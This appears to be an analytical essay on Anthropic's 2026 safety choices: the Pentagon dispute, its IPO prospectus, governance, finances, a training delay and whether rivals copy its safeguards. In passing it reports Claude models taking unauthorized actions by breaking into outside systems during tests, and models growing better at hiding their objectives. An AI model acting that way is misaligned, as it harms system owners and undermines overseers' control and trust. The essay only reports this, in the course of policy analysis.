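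The policy does make it harder to use rivals as an excuse. If their conduct is a major reason for a decision to go ahead, the board and an independent trust must both approve the risk report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the same month that it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic refused to let the US government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The government wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. President Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a company's products out of defence work.

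Anthropic sued. Nolan reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) that a federal court largely sided with the company in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Being able to change a model after selling it can help a developer enforce safety limits, but a military buyer may worry that the developer could let it down in the middle of an operation.

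The direct loss was small. The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, little more than the company now takes in each day. Losing private customers would cost far more. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue rate, losing 1% of its business would cost Anthropic about $680 million a year.

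Anthropic kept growing despite the loss, whatever its size. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces figures from The Register that put revenue at $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Growth that fast could hide either several hundred million dollars of lost sales or new customers who admired Anthropic's stand.

Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* reports that within hours OpenAI announced its own deal to supply models for classified networks, on terms that left broad room for military use. If OpenAI's models can do the same job, Anthropic's refusal mainly changed who supplied the government, as in the cell of the two-firm table where one firm is careful and the other takes its business. The refusal would have achieved more if Anthropic's models were much better than anyone else's, or if OpenAI had insisted on the same limits.

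The government's argument has some force, because elected officials answer to voters for how the military uses a lawful tool, and a supplier does not. Anthropic argues that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that legislators never considered, so existing law may not adequately restrict them.

The dispute also reverses a pattern from airlines and driverless taxis, where the threat of losing permission to operate was the strongest reason to be careful. Here, a government punished a company for keeping a limit. Other developers will have noticed that refusing one customer can cost a company much more than that customer's contract.

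### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus, which describes the company to potential investors, on 26 October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation and must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

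A duty to balance is weaker than a duty to put the mission first. It lets Anthropic's directors give up profit for safety but does not require them to in any particular case. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) calls this discretion "wiggle room". Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance. If Anthropic harmed outsiders as DuPont harmed its neighbours, the outsiders could sue for their injuries but not for a failure to consider their interests.

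Anthropic is unusually frank about danger in its filing, telling investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, and that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company counts these harms only where they might cost shareholders money. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, wants it to publish a second document on the harm its products could do to everyone else. The omission is unsurprising, since a prospectus exists to warn investors, but it means the longest public account of Anthropic's risks mostly leaves out this externality.

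Anthropic also warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". DuPont's lawyers responded to a similar risk by teaching employees what not to write down. Anthropic has kept publishing, but its incentive to say less will grow as lawsuits increase.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Nolan thinks the filing's risk disclosures may be the wildest ever from a company going public. The two judgments differ mainly because the filing is startling compared with an ordinary prospectus but mild for a company whose chief executive puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

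### Who controls the company

Ordinary shareholders have little power over Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. Amodei and the six other founders control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

Mowshowitz reads this as lasting control by the founders, who can overrule the trust if employees join them. The filing's cover page fits that reading, because it gives the trust its authority only "generally" and creates a class of employee shares that vote on limited matters. But the founders cannot normally choose most of the directors, so the trust has more formal power than Mowshowitz's summary suggests. Mowshowitz also calls the trust a good governance body, not an AI safety body. Anthropic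 lists AI safety first among its trustees' areas of expertise, followed by national security, public policy and social enterprise.

This structure should protect an expensive safety decision from impatient investors. At American coal mines, violations rose after listed companies took over, perhaps because managers feared for their jobs when profits fell, which Amodei has less reason to do. But the structure would protect the founders just as well if they decided to speed up. A low share price would also still make it harder to raise money and to keep employees who own shares.

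Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. That fits version 3.0, in which Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following its recommendations for the industry by itself. Yet five weeks after the filing, it announced a delay of its own. A company that makes a sacrifice without having promised it can stop whenever the sacrifice becomes too expensive.

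### Plenty of cash and large commitments

Anthropic's business came close to breaking even in the first half of 2026. Headlines about the prospectus featured a net loss of $80.7 billion for that period, but about $72.4 billion of it was an accounting adjustment that arose because the company had become more valuable.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion |
| Operating loss, first half | $0.7 billion |
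| Adjusted operating profit, first half | $1.6 billion, or about 10% of revenue |
| Revenue, third quarter | About $17 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | 11% |
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 June | $131 billion |

The adjusted figures are Anthropic's own and leave out some expenses. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) compares the company to a bank because it earned $1.1 billion in interest on its cash in six months, more than its operating loss. At the third quarter's adjusted costs of about $15 billion, its cash would last more than two years without revenue. Anthropic therefore faces hardly any financing constraint and is in a much better position than OpenAI.

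Anthropic's commitments are even larger than its cash. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure, about six years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power. Anthropic can meet bills of that size only if it keeps growing quickly. Its quarterly growth slowed to about 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes to disappointing models, a strong competitor and possibly the time of year.

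So Anthropic can easily pay for safety staff, tests and security. A long delay that lost customers to rivals would be harder to afford, because the company would still have to pay its leases.

### Six weeks in November

Anthropic had already slowed some work in the summer, after its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused some training environments while it added monitoring, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime.

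OpenAI had announced its two-week training pause first, and both companies adopted similar monitoring. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner welcomed OpenAI's pause as a possible guide for handling later safety concerns. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that such steps were a good start but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

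On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced a larger delay and said no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. It will wait longer if its safety work is not good enough by then. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that the company paused the general release of new advanced models.

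*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. If 200 people cost $2 million each a year, the total is $400 million, or about 0.6% of annual revenue. Anthropic gives up more by losing what these employees would otherwise have built.

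If the next model would increase annual revenue by a tenth, or $6.8 billion, a six-week delay would postpone about $800 million in revenue, less than Anthropic earned in interest in the first half of the year. As with OpenAI's pause, losing customers for good would cost more. About 80% of first-half revenue came from customers who pay by usage, and many of them can switch to another company's model quickly. Permanently losing 2% of revenue would cost almost $1.4 billion a year. The pause on releases could be the more expensive of the two measures, because it may hold back models that Anthropic has already paid to develop.

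### Why six weeks may buy three days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposes a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly better model before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build their successors. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment.

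The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example Gan used, estimated how much these measures would delay dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the estimates as medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
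| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the forecasting model, the six-week delay in pretraining pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the real figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers keep working during those weeks, so when training starts in January they can use better methods than they had in November, which makes up for most of the lost time.

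A waiting period has more effect than a single late start because it applies again with every model. Suppose a company needs eight more models to automate its research, and each helps to build the next. Eight 14-day waits would add up to 16 weeks if the researchers could do nothing in the meantime. They can still use the previous model, so the real delay is much shorter, but it grows with each model.

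Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because it is a good part of the few months that separate American developers. Lifland's estimate is consistent with this, because Amodei is describing the company's position in the race and Lifland is estimating when AI will become dangerous. A measure can use up much of its developer's lead while delaying dangerous AI by only a few days.

Those days also don't measure the full benefit. Anthropic is meant to use the delay to make its models harder to steal and better behaved, and a safer model would be worth having even if it arrived on the original date. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants it to be longer, and he doubts that a slowdown in one country would be enough. The AI Futures Project would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international agreement.

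### One day's share price

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher after the announcement and closed up 15.9% at $106.45. If investors were rewarding the company for being careful, other developers would have a financial reason to copy it.

That explanation is hard to believe, because the rise was larger than a six-week delay could plausibly be worth to shareholders. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, when the shares closed 17% above their offer price of $83. The rise on 30 November therefore added about $260 billion, more than three times what the share sale had raised.

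Investors had also heard industry rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption. Anthropic did not confirm this and some experts doubted it, but investors who believed it would have had a reason to buy. Some may also have reasoned that only a company with a comfortable lead would volunteer to wait. If so, they were buying because they thought Anthropic was ahead, and a company in third place could not expect investors to respond the same way.

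The shares had traded for less than two weeks and had already dropped below their offer price and recovered. If a share price often moves by 6% in a day for unrelated reasons, one announcement is not enough to tell whether a 7% rise was a response to it. Averaging 36 similar announcements would reduce the margin of error to about two percentage points, which is why the studies of plane crashes used dozens of accidents. The fall in Alphabet's share price after the mistake in Bard's advertisement is weak evidence for the same reason. The price on 30 November shows at most that investors did not panic.

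### Which measures rivals copied

Amodei justifies working at the front of a dangerous industry by arguing that a careful leader can start a "race to the top". Other companies adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and they imitate its practices because employees, customers and journalists prefer them. Amodei says that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

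If researchers accepted lower pay to work at a safer company, firms would have a selfish reason to be careful. Suppose 100 sought-after researchers would each accept $1 million a year less to work at a company with a certain safety practice. A rival that adopts the practice saves up to $100 million a year on their pay, so it will copy a practice that costs $50 million but not a delay that costs $1 billion.

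The evidence that rivals do copy Anthropic is mixed.

| Anthropic's measure | What happened at rivals | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, 2023 | Google published one in May 2024, and twelve companies published or updated one in 2025 | Governments asked for them at the Seoul summit |
| Test for flattery, 2022 | OpenAI's release checks still had none in April 2025 | OpenAI may not have seen flattery as a danger |
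| Limits on military and surveillance uses, 2026 | OpenAI agreed within hours to supply classified networks | Pressure from the government |
| Restricted release of its most advanced model, 2026 | Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon, then sold a stronger model six weeks later | Fear of hackers and of a government ban |
| Evaluators with employee-like access, September 2026 | The White House Accord called for similar outside checks at six companies | The summer's break-ins |

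Rivals have been most willing to adopt documents and checks, which cost money but lose them little market share. They have been slower to give up customers, as the decision rule predicts. The missing flattery test doesn't fit this pattern, because it would have cost little to run, though acting on its results would have been expensive. Google's restriction of Argon doesn't fit either, but Google had to consider the government as well as Anthropic's example.

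Recruits may not be the main way Anthropic influences other companies. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants them to, which could mislead other companies about how much it matters. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers signed a petition to pace AI development, and one compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Given these concerns among its own staff, OpenAI might have adopted some of the same measures even if Anthropic had never existed.

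### Does Anthropic speed up the race?

Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. A leading company has the most influence over its rivals, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". At Anthropic's invitation, researchers from the evaluation group METR studied internal data and interviewed staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that much of the speedup came from AI assistance.

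Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic draws its competitors into two races, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence, and that this is not worth it if even the safest company is not safe enough. Amodei concedes that a company in second place can still influence others, though less powerfully, which weakens the case for leading. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models improve themselves. This would be hard to reconcile with a call for limits on self-improvement, unless the limits applied to everyone.

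In Gan's model, adding a third developer raises the probability of catastrophe from 53% to 75%, and a fivefold increase in everyone's safety research lowers it to 54%. A third company that persuaded every developer to make that increase would therefore only roughly offset the danger its entry added. This comparison overstates the danger Anthropic added if another company would have taken its place, or if its founders would have worked just as fast at OpenAI, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

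Some critics no longer trust Anthropic on safety. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. When the company proposed a global way to slow AI earlier in the year, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that the proposal was not "a genuine call to slow down".

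The November delay is some evidence against Giansiracusa, since Anthropic accepted a cost that no law required and no rival had agreed to share, but the evidence is limited because the delay is short and research continues. January should be a better test. If the safety work is unfinished then and a competitor has just released a stronger model, Anthropic will have to choose between extending the delay, as it has said it will, and starting to train.
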